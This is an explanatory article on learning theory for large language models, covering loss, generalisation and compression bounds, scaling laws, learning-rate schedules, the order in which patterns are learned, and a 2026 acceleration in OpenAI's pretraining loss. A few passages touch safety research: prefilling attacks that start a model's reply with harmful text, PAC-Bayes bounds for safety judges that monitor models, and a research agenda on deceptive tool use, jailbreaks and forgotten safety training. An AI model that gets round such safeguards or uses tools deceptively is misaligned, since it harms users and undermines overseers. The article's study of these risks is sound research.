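# Learning theory and the dynamics of training and token generation in large language models

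## What there is to predict, and what learning theory starts from

Learning theory is the mathematical study of systems that improve with data. It first examined which functions a simple model can represent, and later when a rule that fits a finite sample will also hold beyond it. This older theory is hard to apply to large language models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) recounts how neural networks turned out to generalise better than the classical guarantees could explain. It argues that a different kind of theory is now forming that prioritises accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, calling the present understanding of language models "disproportionately nascent" compared with the engineering.

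### From scores to text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, tens of thousands. From the tokens so far, the context, it computes one score $s_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens might be given the context "The cat sat on the" and assign scores of 2 to "mat", 1 to "floor" and −1 to "moon". These scores become probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The loss on the next token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.35 nats if the next token is "mat" and 3.35 nats if it is "moon". A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats on every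 token.

The scores depend on the model's parameters, which number in the billions in a large model. Training changes them in small steps, in the basic form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss on a batch of text, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. In the toy case, let the three scores themselves be the parameters, and suppose the text went on with "floor". One step with $\eta = 1$ moves the scores to 1.295, 1.741 and −1.035, and the probability of "floor" rises from 0.26 to 0.59. In a real model the same parameters serve every context, so a step that makes "floor" likelier here also shifts probabilities in places nobody was looking at. As Simon and colleagues stress, nothing in this process is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight,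 gradient and loss. What makes it hard to predict is the number of parts and the way they interact.

Developers apply such steps in stages and save checkpoints (copies of the parameters at one moment) as they go. Pretraining comes first and takes longest. In this stage the model learns to predict the next token of a huge text corpus. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller set of chosen examples or preferences, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The simplest version uses the step described above, but replaces the corpus's token with the model's own and multiplies the step by the score. The training data therefore change as the model changes. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observe that the usual methods for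 making a model behave well all work by changing its training data. Developers control the model indirectly, because they pick the examples and training finds some set of parameters that fits them.

To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the model again. The complete output is a rollout, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the earlier ones:

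$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A rollout of three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 has probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.315. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to quite different texts.

The two processes to predict are training and rollouts. In training, the parameters change over thousands or millions of steps. In a rollout, the parameters are fixed and only the context changes, one token at a time. If a model starts repeating itself at the ten-thousandth token, its parameters are the same as they were at the first. Only its input has changed, and the model generated most of that input. A theory of training has to predict which function a given recipe will produce. A theory of rollouts takes that function as given and predicts what happens when its output is repeatedly fed back as input, so that a badly sampled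 early token stays in the context and can affect everything after it.

### Risk, generalisation and inductive bias

Learning theorists call the average loss over a given sample the empirical risk, and the average loss over the whole distribution behind the sample the expected risk. A spam filter that errs on 100 of 5,000 training emails has an empirical risk of 0.02. Its expected risk is its error rate over all the mail it might receive, which nobody can compute because the distribution is unknown. The filter's empirical risk also underestimates its expected risk because, as Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) point out in *Bound to Disagree*, empirical risk becomes biased once the same data has helped to choose the model. In the extreme case, a filter that only stores the 5,000 emails with their labels has an empirical risk of zero but can only guess on new mail. Generalisation means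 doing well on new data, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two risks.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) splits a language model's expected loss into the unpredictability of the text itself, the model's failure to fit its training data, and the generalisation gap. In a made-up but plausible example, these might contribute 1.70, 0.30 and 0.02 nats respectively to a loss of 2.02. The generalisation gap tends to be very small compared with the other two parts in pretraining, where the model sees most text only about once.

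We cannot tell from a small gap on familiar text which rule the model has learned. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that lists 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then asks for 68 − 60. The answer is 8 if the model does the arithmetic and 4 if it continues the sequence of answers. Both rules fit all three examples, so the choice between them must come from the learner. A learner's preference among rules that fit equally well is its inductive bias.

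Bayesian statistics represents the preference with numerical weights. Suppose that before seeing the examples we give "do the sum" a weight of 0.8 and "count upwards" a weight of 0.2, and that each rule gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. These starting weights are the prior. Both rules predict the three examples equally well, so those examples don't change the weights; only an example on which the rules disagree can. Suppose a fourth example is 68 − 60 = 8, and the counting rule gives that answer a probability of 0.01. We multiply each rule's weight by the probability it gave the answer, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Counting is left with 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.792), or about 0.0025. The updated weights are the posterior.

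The same calculation works for regions of a network's parameter space. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write the posterior weight of a region $U$ after $n$ samples as proportional to

$$\int_U e^{-n\,\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $\ell_n(w)$ is the empirical loss at parameters $w$ and $\varphi$ is the prior. A region can therefore gain weight by fitting well or simply by being large. They add an important warning: the parameters that gradient steps find need not be the ones that the posterior favours. Treating training as Bayesian updating is an assumption, and any forecast built on it inherits the risk that it is wrong.

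### Why low loss does not settle behaviour

Consider a habit that matters on one token in a million and costs 10 nats there, which means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of only 0.000045. Its contribution to the average loss is

$$10^{-6} \times 10 = 0.00001 \text{ nats}$$

For a model with a loss of 2 nats, a 5% difference is ten thousand times larger than the habit's contribution to the average loss, so nobody will find the habit by looking at that average. Training may still act on it, because a corpus of a trillion tokens contains a million occasions for correcting it. Contexts that are one in a million in the corpus can also be much more common in use, and a user whose work consists of them will encounter the habit all day. A habit that appears only in contexts missing from the corpus adds nothing to the corpus loss.

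In practice, models of equal loss do behave alike on some measures. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of Pythia, a family of openly released research models, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Apart from a few outliers, runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, developed very similarly.

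More targeted tests reveal differences between such runs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, again varying only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using only questions whose cities all lay in the Americas or all lay outside them, and tested it on questions that mixed the two. The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. To test whether the models' internal maps were responsible, Yang and Park fed the cities' true coordinates into the network throughout training in a separate version of the set-up. Accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. The setting is tiny and artificial, but the experiment shows cause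 and effect, which comparisons of large models seldom do.

Even within a single run, behaviour can change sharply while the loss barely moves. On the counting puzzle above, Wen and colleagues found that OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The pretraining loss and scores on ten common datasets looked stable throughout. Wen and colleagues also gave the same later training to two checkpoints, one chosen because it did well on such puzzles and the other because it did badly. Afterwards, the first resisted 53% of attacks that began the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer, and the second resisted 21%.

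A model can also get worse at a skill while its loss falls. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), the loss of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters fell at every measured checkpoint between step 1,000 and step 10,000, from 3.73 to 2.68 nats. Meanwhile, its accuracy at choosing the right name to complete a sentence fell below chance and then recovered. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes one way such a mismatch can arise. When the training contexts vary too little, a model can reach the lowest possible loss on them with a solution that fails elsewhere. With more varied contexts, that solution may no longer achieve the lowest loss.

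### What compression bounds certify

The most developed guarantees in learning theory are generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on expected risk that hold with high probability, say 95%, over the draw of the training sample. Many fail on large networks. In a comparison by Bazinet and colleagues, some older families of bounds cannot be computed for such networks, and others are vacuous, meaning they guarantee performance no better than guessing.

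The bounds that work rest on compression. For a model $h$ and $m$ independent examples, one standard form is

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

Here $R$ is the expected risk, $\hat R$ is the empirical risk, $\Delta$ is the range of the loss, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $P(h)$ is the prior weight of $h$, fixed before seeing the data. If every extra bit in the compressed file halves that weight, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 0.69 times the file size in bits. There are few short files, so one of them is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. If a classifier compresses to 1,000 bits and errs on 5% of 100,000 examples, its expected error is at most about 11% with 95% confidence. If it needed a million bits, the added term would exceed 1 and the bound would be useless. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct")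 extends the bound from one model to a posterior $Q$ over many models. It replaces $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues gave the first such bounds for language models that were better than guessing. They treated whole documents as the independent examples and trained a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, in a form restricted enough to compress extremely well. The upper bound on its loss was 8.4 nats per token, compared with 10.8 for guessing, and the upper bound on its rate of wrong first guesses was 96.41%. This restricted model often wrote ungrammatical text. The same architecture with ordinary training reached a loss of 3.0 nats per token on held-out text, but its bound was 49, which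 is useless because guessing already achieves 10.8.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count tokens instead of documents as data points, which gave them 1.2 trillion in one corpus. That was enough to prove meaningful bounds for models people actually used. With parameters rounded to about 2 bits each, Meta's LLaMA2 got a bound of 3.0 nats with 7 billion parameters and 4.4 with 70 billion, against 10.4 for guessing. The larger model's bound was worse because its larger file size outweighed its better fit to the text. The guarantee is also narrower than one based on documents, because it covers only contexts that occurred in the sampled text, with just the next token drawn afresh.

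Finzi and colleagues tightened the method by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Writing $V$ for the vocabulary size, their limit on the generalisation gap has four parts:

$$C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{rounding loss}$$

The complexity $C$ is close to the number of parameters per training token, times the bits per parameter, times 0.69. For a typical model with one parameter per 20 tokens and 3 bits per parameter, the paper's estimate of $C$ is about 1/9. The variation term $\Sigma$ and the rounding loss are each about 0.1, and $\ln V$ is about 11. The four terms added to the training loss are then 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, which total about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound guarantees an expected loss below 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. On Pythia models rounded to 4 bits, the bound improved with model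 size.

This result matters because it rules out that such models have merely memorised their corpus, but it is far too coarse for predicting a named behaviour. The permitted gap of 1.8 nats is 180,000 times what the one-in-a-million habit adds to the average loss, so a model with the habit and a model without it can satisfy the same bound. Because loss is never negative, an average of 3.8 nats also implies that at most 38% of tokens have a loss of 10 nats or more, but the habit requires only 0.0001%. The bound also averages over contexts from human text, whereas behaviour occurs in rollouts, where the model writes the context. Finzi and colleagues note that their result limits only the token-wise gap, and that a limit on the quality of generated text might be more relevant. Lotfi and colleagues similarly noted in 2023 that such bounds may fail to capture biases.

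*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) is a useful exception. It bounds how often a judge, a model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe, gets the label wrong. This is possible because the method counts only the bits of a small adjustment to an already capable judge (80 bits in one configuration), uses the labelling error itself as the loss, and assumes that the labelled prompts and answers are drawn independently from the same source the judge will monitor. By the simple formula above, 80 bits and 10,000 labelled pairs give a margin of about 5 percentage points; the 1,000-bit classifier, with ten times as many examples, had a margin of about 6. The bound stops applying when the source changes, so a new system prompt, sampling method or mix of users requires a new calculation. It also does not limit how often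 the monitored model misbehaves.

### What the UK AI Security Institute asks for

Safety researchers want much more than a guarantee about average loss. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and funds research on reducing them. Its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, asks for indicators that predict failures, proofs that some things are impossible, and better training methods. For training, it calls for a theory that uses a few summary variables to predict the outcome of a given set-up. It also asks for something like a phase diagram, showing which conditions lead a run to memorise or to generalise, and to harmless or deceptive use of tools. Other questions are which inductive biases come from the optimiser, the architecture and the data, and whether it is possible to calculate a limit on how fast a model forgets its safety training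 during further fine-tuning. For models that keep learning from their context after release, the agenda asks for early warnings of sudden change.

According to the agenda, most accounts of why models fail in unfamiliar situations are "post-hoc stories", whereas a quantitative theory could have predicted the failures. The agenda's open questions include a compression bound on the remaining probability of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that a fund backed by government, industry and charities awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, which has closed. UK AISI lists learning theory among the projects' fields.

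### The steps of a prediction

Among other things, Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to be mathematical, to be testable with simple, repeatable measurements, and to come with a clear statement of where it stops working. For a single prediction about a language model, meeting these demands takes five steps. For example, 15 of the 278 city models scored 0.30 or more on the mixed questions, and one might hope to identify those 15 before fine-tuning.

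1. **Choose an observable.** It should be something that another person could measure in the same way, from a checkpoint or a set of rollouts. "Accuracy on the mixed questions after fine-tuning" will do; "understanding of geography" will not.
2. **State the assumptions.** Here: a lower pretraining loss means a better internal map, and a better map means better answers to the mixed questions.
3. **Derive a number or an ordering.** If loss alone ranked the models, all 15 good ones would be among the 27 with the lowest loss, roughly a tenth of the total.
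4. **Name a rival prediction.** If loss carried no information, chance would put 15 × 27/278 of them there, or about 1.5.
5. **Measure.** Yang and Park found 2. A simple linear readout of the models' internal representations, taken before any fine-tuning, did better, with 7 of the 15 in its top tenth.

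## Forecasting the loss and the order in which patterns are learned

Pretraining loss did little to identify the good city models, but it is much easier to forecast than a model's behaviour. It usually changes smoothly with the size of a training run, and anyone with a checkpoint and some text can measure it. Developers also have a strong reason to estimate it before paying for a large run.

### Extrapolating a power law

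A scaling law is a formula that developers fit to small training runs and use to estimate the loss of larger ones. When only the amount of data varies, the usual form is

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\,b}}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$, $B$ and $b$ are constants to fit. $E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The rest, $L - E$, is the reducible loss. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies it by the same factor, $10^{-b}$.

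This makes it possible to extrapolate by hand. Suppose runs on 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens end with losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36 nats. The loss falls by 0.40 and then by 0.24, so each fall is 0.6 times the one before. A trillion tokens should therefore lower the loss by another 0.144, to 2.216 nats. All the falls after 100 billion tokens add up to 0.36, which puts the floor at 2.00 nats, and $b$ is 0.22.

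Small errors grow quickly in such a forecast. If the third run had ended at 2.37 instead of 2.36, the forecast for a trillion tokens would be 2.238 and the floor 2.06. An error of 0.01 nats in the third run changes the forecast one tenfold step later by 0.02 and the floor by 0.06. The quality of the fit cannot reveal such an error, because three constants can match three points exactly.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a version with a second term for the number of parameters, $N$:

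$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats. With ten times the data, the last term would shrink to 0.086 and the loss would fall by 0.078.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the plots in the Chinchilla paper and refitted the same formula, getting a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37. At Chinchilla's size, the losses predicted by the two fits differ by less than 0.04 nats. But the refitted formula predicts that ten times the data would lower the loss by only 0.043 nats, little more than half the drop predicted by the original. Fits that agree closely on existing data can therefore lead to different decisions about whether to pay for the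 next run.

### Deriving the exponent from the text

A scaling exponent fitted to past runs summarises their results but does not explain them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent from two measurable properties of the training text. Their theory covers the data-limited case, in which the model is large enough and trained for long enough that only the amount of text limits its performance.

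The first property is how much a longer context helps. Let $H_n$ be the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens, which is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with a context of that length. It falls as $n$ grows, and the theory assumes that it approaches its limit as a power law:

$$H_n - H_\infty \sim n^{-\gamma}$$

When $\gamma$ is large, the next token quickly becomes easier to predict as the context grows. With $\gamma = 0.325$, doubling the context removes about 20% of the remaining gap.

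The second property is how fast the statistical connection between two tokens fades with distance. For every pair of vocabulary items, one can compare how often the second occurs $n$ places after the first with how often it would do so by chance. The differences form a large table, and the largest singular value of that table measures the strongest pattern in it. The theory assumes that this strength also follows a power law:

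$$\|C(n)\| \sim n^{-\beta}$$

A finite corpus measures these connections imperfectly. As in an opinion poll, the random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it is proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. A pattern half as strong therefore takes four times as much text to detect. Tokens $n$ places back become useful to the model roughly when their connection to the next token stands out from the noise. Setting $n^{-\beta}$ equal to $D^{-1/2}$ gives the longest distance that the model can exploit, which Cagnetta and colleagues call the prediction horizon:

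$$n^*(D) \sim D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model makes good use of everything inside the horizon, its loss is close to the entropy at that distance. Putting $n^*$ into the first power law gives

$$L(D) - H_\infty \sim \left(D^{1/(2\beta)}\right)^{-\gamma} = D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The scaling exponent is thus $\gamma/(2\beta)$. More text extends the horizon at a rate that depends on $\beta$, and the longer horizon lowers the loss at a rate that depends on $\gamma$. The factor of 2 comes from the square root in the sampling error.

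Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties on TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). The last two columns of the table below follow from the predicted exponents.

| Corpus | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Reducible loss left after 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 65% | 42 times |
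| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 72% | 136 times |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on slices of different sizes. The slopes of the measured loss curves matched the predictions. For the GPT-2-style models, the 95% confidence intervals for the fitted exponents overlapped the prediction at all 8 points on WikiText and at up to 10 of the first 12 on TinyStories.

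A second test used a separate loss curve for each context length $n$. The theory predicts that these very different curves will coincide if the amount of data is divided by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss is multiplied by $n^\gamma$, and they largely did. This test is more demanding than the first because the same two numbers, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, must align all the curves.

The prediction depends on the model quickly learning to use the context within its horizon. If it learns slowly, with an exponent $\delta$ smaller than $\gamma/(2\beta)$, then $\delta$ determines how fast the loss falls. The measured exponents for contexts of up to 12 tokens were all large enough. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail this condition.

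There are far too many possible contexts to estimate $H_n$ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of a well-trained model instead. Models of quite different designs gave consistent values, so $\gamma$ seems to be a property of the text. Still, a forecaster has to train a model before making the forecast. The theory also supplies only the slope, so predicting a loss in nats requires fitting the floor and the constant $B$. Small uncertainties in the slope greatly change the forecast. On WikiText, the stated error of 0.025 means that halving the reducible loss could take anywhere from 65 to 390 times as much data.

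The horizons in these experiments reached a few tens of tokens. Current models have contexts of 100,000 tokens or more and train on trillions of tokens, and nobody has shown that the two power laws hold at those scales. On WikiText, the decay of correlations already changes slope at a distance of about 32 tokens.

### The learning rate and the shape of the curve

A scaling law gives the loss at the end of a run. The loss curve up to that point depends heavily on the learning rate, the step size $\eta$ in the training formula. Developers rarely keep it constant. Many lower it along a cosine curve, while others hold it steady for most of the run and then reduce it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss drops sharply.

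Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling for Large Model Training*, compared real loss curves with a guarantee from convex optimisation. This branch of mathematics deals with bowl-shaped surfaces, on which a straight line between two points never dips below the surface. Suppose that training starts at distance $R$ from the minimum, takes $T$ steps of sizes $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_T$, and meets gradients no larger than $G$. The expected excess loss at the last step is then at most

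$$\frac{R^2 + G^2\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t^2}{2\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t} + \frac{G^2}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \frac{\eta_k}{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}\eta_t}\cdot\frac{\sum_{t=k}^{T}\eta_t^2}{\sum_{t=k}^{T}\eta_t}$$

The first fraction reflects a trade-off in which larger steps cover the distance faster but add more noise. The second part is the added loss from stopping at one particular point. It is large when the steps near the end are still large, because the last few noisy gradients can then move the parameters away from good values.

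For example, suppose $R$ and $G$ are 1, training takes 10,000 steps, and each schedule uses its best peak learning rate. The bound is then 0.033 for a constant rate and 0.020 for a rate that falls linearly throughout the run. Holding the rate constant for 80% of the run and then lowering it to zero gives 0.022, so a cooldown over the last fifth achieves almost 90% of the improvement from linear decay. By the same calculation, the best peak rate is about 0.010 for linear decay and 0.005 for the cooldown schedule. A developer who has tuned one schedule can therefore estimate the best rate for the other without a new search.

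Schaipp and colleagues found that the bound, plotted over a training run, has much the same shape as real loss curves, including the sudden drop during cooldown. They also used the theory to choose the learning rate when extending a run or switching schedules, which noticeably improved the results for Llama-type models with 124 and 210 million parameters.

The bound assumes a convex loss surface and plain gradient steps. Neither assumption holds in language model training, so this agreement is an empirical finding that the theory does not guarantee. The bound also lacks realistic values of $R$ and $G$, so it can only be used to compare schedules and predict the shape of the curve.

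This effect matters when fitting a scaling law, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run, when the learning rate is still high, has a higher loss than a shorter run that finished its cooldown on the same number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws to comparisons of this kind.

### Why stronger patterns come first

Models with equal loss can behave differently, so a forecaster may also want to know the order in which a model learns the patterns in its data. The simplest worked-out case is the deep linear network, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved in *Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning in Deep Linear Neural Networks*.

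Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but two matrices learn it differently. The correlations between inputs and outputs split into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$. In the simplest case, the network represents a pattern by the product $u = ab$ of one weight from each layer, with the two weights equal. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the other weight and to the remaining error, $s - u$. For the product, this gives

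$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u)$$

where time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because $u$ is small, then accelerates, and finally levels off at $s$. Starting from $u_0$, the pattern is half learned at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)$$

If two patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the stronger is half learned at $t = 1.33$ and the weaker at $t = 3.45$, which is 2.6 times as long. The ratio approaches 3 as the starting weights shrink. At $t = 2$ the network has learned 98% of the strong pattern and only 5% of the weak one. Its squared-error loss has dropped from 5.0 to 0.45, and nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the weak pattern. Over the whole of training, the loss falls steeply, levels off, and then falls again by a much smaller amount.

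This result requires depth. In a network with a single matrix, the equation is $du/dt = s - u$, and both patterns are half learned at $t = 0.69$. The derivation also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights are small. Language models violate all of these assumptions to some degree, and they are not linear. The result still suggests a testable hypothesis for them, that the more strongly correlated of two patterns in the data should appear first. A sudden improvement need not mean that the network has switched to a solution of different complexity, the kind of change that the local learning coefficient is meant to detect.

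### Phases in real language models

Nearby tokens are more strongly connected than distant ones, so both theories suggest that models should learn to use short contexts before long ones. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the data needed to use a token $n$ places back grows as $n^{2\beta}$. On TinyStories, this means a model needs nearly 40 times as much text to use the eighth token back as to use the first.

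Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) provide the broadest test of this order in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They measured the probabilities that 1,418 checkpoints assigned to words in ordinary sentences that were not in the training data. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included transformers, the usual architecture for language models, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV.

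They compared the models' probabilities with $n$-gram probabilities from the training corpus. A 1-gram probability is a word's frequency, and a 3-gram probability is based on how often the word follows the two words before it. In every family of models, the match with word frequency peaked first, then the match with 2-grams, then with 3-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, particularly in larger models.

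The timing barely depended on the random seed. Michaelov and colleagues trained new models on identical data, and the log-probabilities of any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards, even between different architectures. This is strong evidence that the data and the next-token objective largely determine the order in which models learn patterns.

Michaelov and colleagues also report that word frequency, $n$-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level log-probabilities. That is a maximum, and less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that log-probabilities vary between words with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The unexplained 2% of the variance then has a standard deviation of

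$$3 \times \sqrt{0.02} = 0.42 \text{ nats}$$

so the three heuristics would typically misjudge a word's probability by a factor of about 1.5. Errors of that size are harmless if one wants to describe average behaviour. They are serious if the question is which of two answers the model prefers, and the errors may well be largest where the model is reasoning.

A study from June 2026 seems at first to show the opposite. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which every sentence has a core of four tokens, one each from the categories M, N, P and Q, in that order. N, P and Q are subdivided. A token from the first half of N can be followed only by a token from the first half of P and then one from the first half of Q. At the finest level, tokens from each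 quarter of P can be followed only by tokens from one particular quarter of Q.

Wang and colleagues saved the model every 1,000 steps and examined how its internal vectors for the P and Q tokens clustered. The clusters separated the broad categories by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000, and the quarters only by step 134,000. The model started with overly general rules and then narrowed them. Some theories of how children learn language would predict the opposite order, from narrow rules to general ones.

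The deep linear network offers an explanation. Treat the M, N and P tokens as the input and the Q token as the target. All three inputs indicate that some Q token comes next, N and P both indicate which half it belongs to, and P alone indicates the quarter. A short calculation gives these three patterns strengths in the ratio

$$\sqrt{3} : \sqrt{2} : 1$$

which is the right order. The timing is wrong, however. If learning time were inversely proportional to strength and the quarters took 134,000 steps, the broad categories should take about 77,000 and the halves about 95,000, much later than Wang and colleagues observed. The inputs in this language are correlated with one another, which the simple theory excludes, so it is no surprise that it gets only the ranking.

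The study also shows that the $n$-gram account is incomplete, because context length only partly determines the order of learning. In this language, the token just before Q is enough to identify the correct quarter, so a model that mastered all two-token statistics first would learn all three levels at once. The model in the experiment instead first learned a blurred version of these statistics and sharpened it later.

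"Abstract" can also mean something else. In a different artificial language, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, study sentences built up from hidden symbols, much as words form phrases and phrases form clauses. Each hidden symbol can expand in $m$ different ways, and there are $v$ symbols at each level. To discover the hidden symbols at level $\ell$, a model trained to predict tokens needs a number of sentences proportional to

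$$v\,m^{\ell+2}$$

With $v = 8$ and $m = 4$, this is 512 for the first level, 2,048 for the second and 8,192 for the third. The low levels are learned first here because a high-level symbol is separated from the tokens by a long chain of choices, which weakens its correlation with any single token. This distance is what makes the symbol abstract, whereas a category in the experiment by Wang and colleagues is abstract because it covers many tokens, which makes its signal strong.

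The order would change with the training objective. Korchinski and colleagues prove that a method which predicts its own hidden symbols instead of tokens can find every level with roughly $v\,m^3$ sentences, up to logarithmic factors. Forecasting the order therefore requires naming a pattern, working out how strong its signal is under the given objective, and comparing it with a rival pattern, because "models learn simple things first" is too vague to predict which comes first.

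### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) released a long record of losses for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use these figures as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the "log-perplexity" in the record is the loss itself. A loss of 0.76 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1, equivalent to choosing between about two equally likely tokens each time. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

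Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to loss against date for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since put the factor at between four and ten, depending on the fitting method.

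Extending the old line from February to November would have given a forecast fall of about 0.017 nats. The new line falls by 0.117 nats over the same nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

A simple scaling law would also have missed the break if the forecaster had assumed steady growth in computing power, because the loss should then fall by less each year. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the reducible loss is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the exponent −0.15 when data and parameters grow in the best proportion. If computing power quadruples every year, the reducible loss shrinks by 19% a year. Starting from 0.40 nats, it would fall by 0.077 in the first year, 0.062 in the second and 0.050 in the third.

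The break thus refutes both the straight line through time and the combination of the scaling law with steady growth. It does not show whether the scaling law or the assumption of steady growth was wrong, because a scaling law relates loss to data, parameters or computing power, and OpenAI's chart shows only dates. For this reason, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same plot against training compute.

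Without that plot, we can only ask how large an increase in inputs would be needed. We measure inputs as "effective" computing power, which includes gains from better methods and data as well as from more hardware. If the loss fell from 0.88 to 0.76, then with the exponent above, the required increase depends almost entirely on the unknown floor. It is a factor of 2.6 if the floor is zero, 12 if it is 0.5, and about 120 if it is 0.65. The same fall in loss could therefore reflect an unremarkable increase in effective computing power or an extraordinary one.

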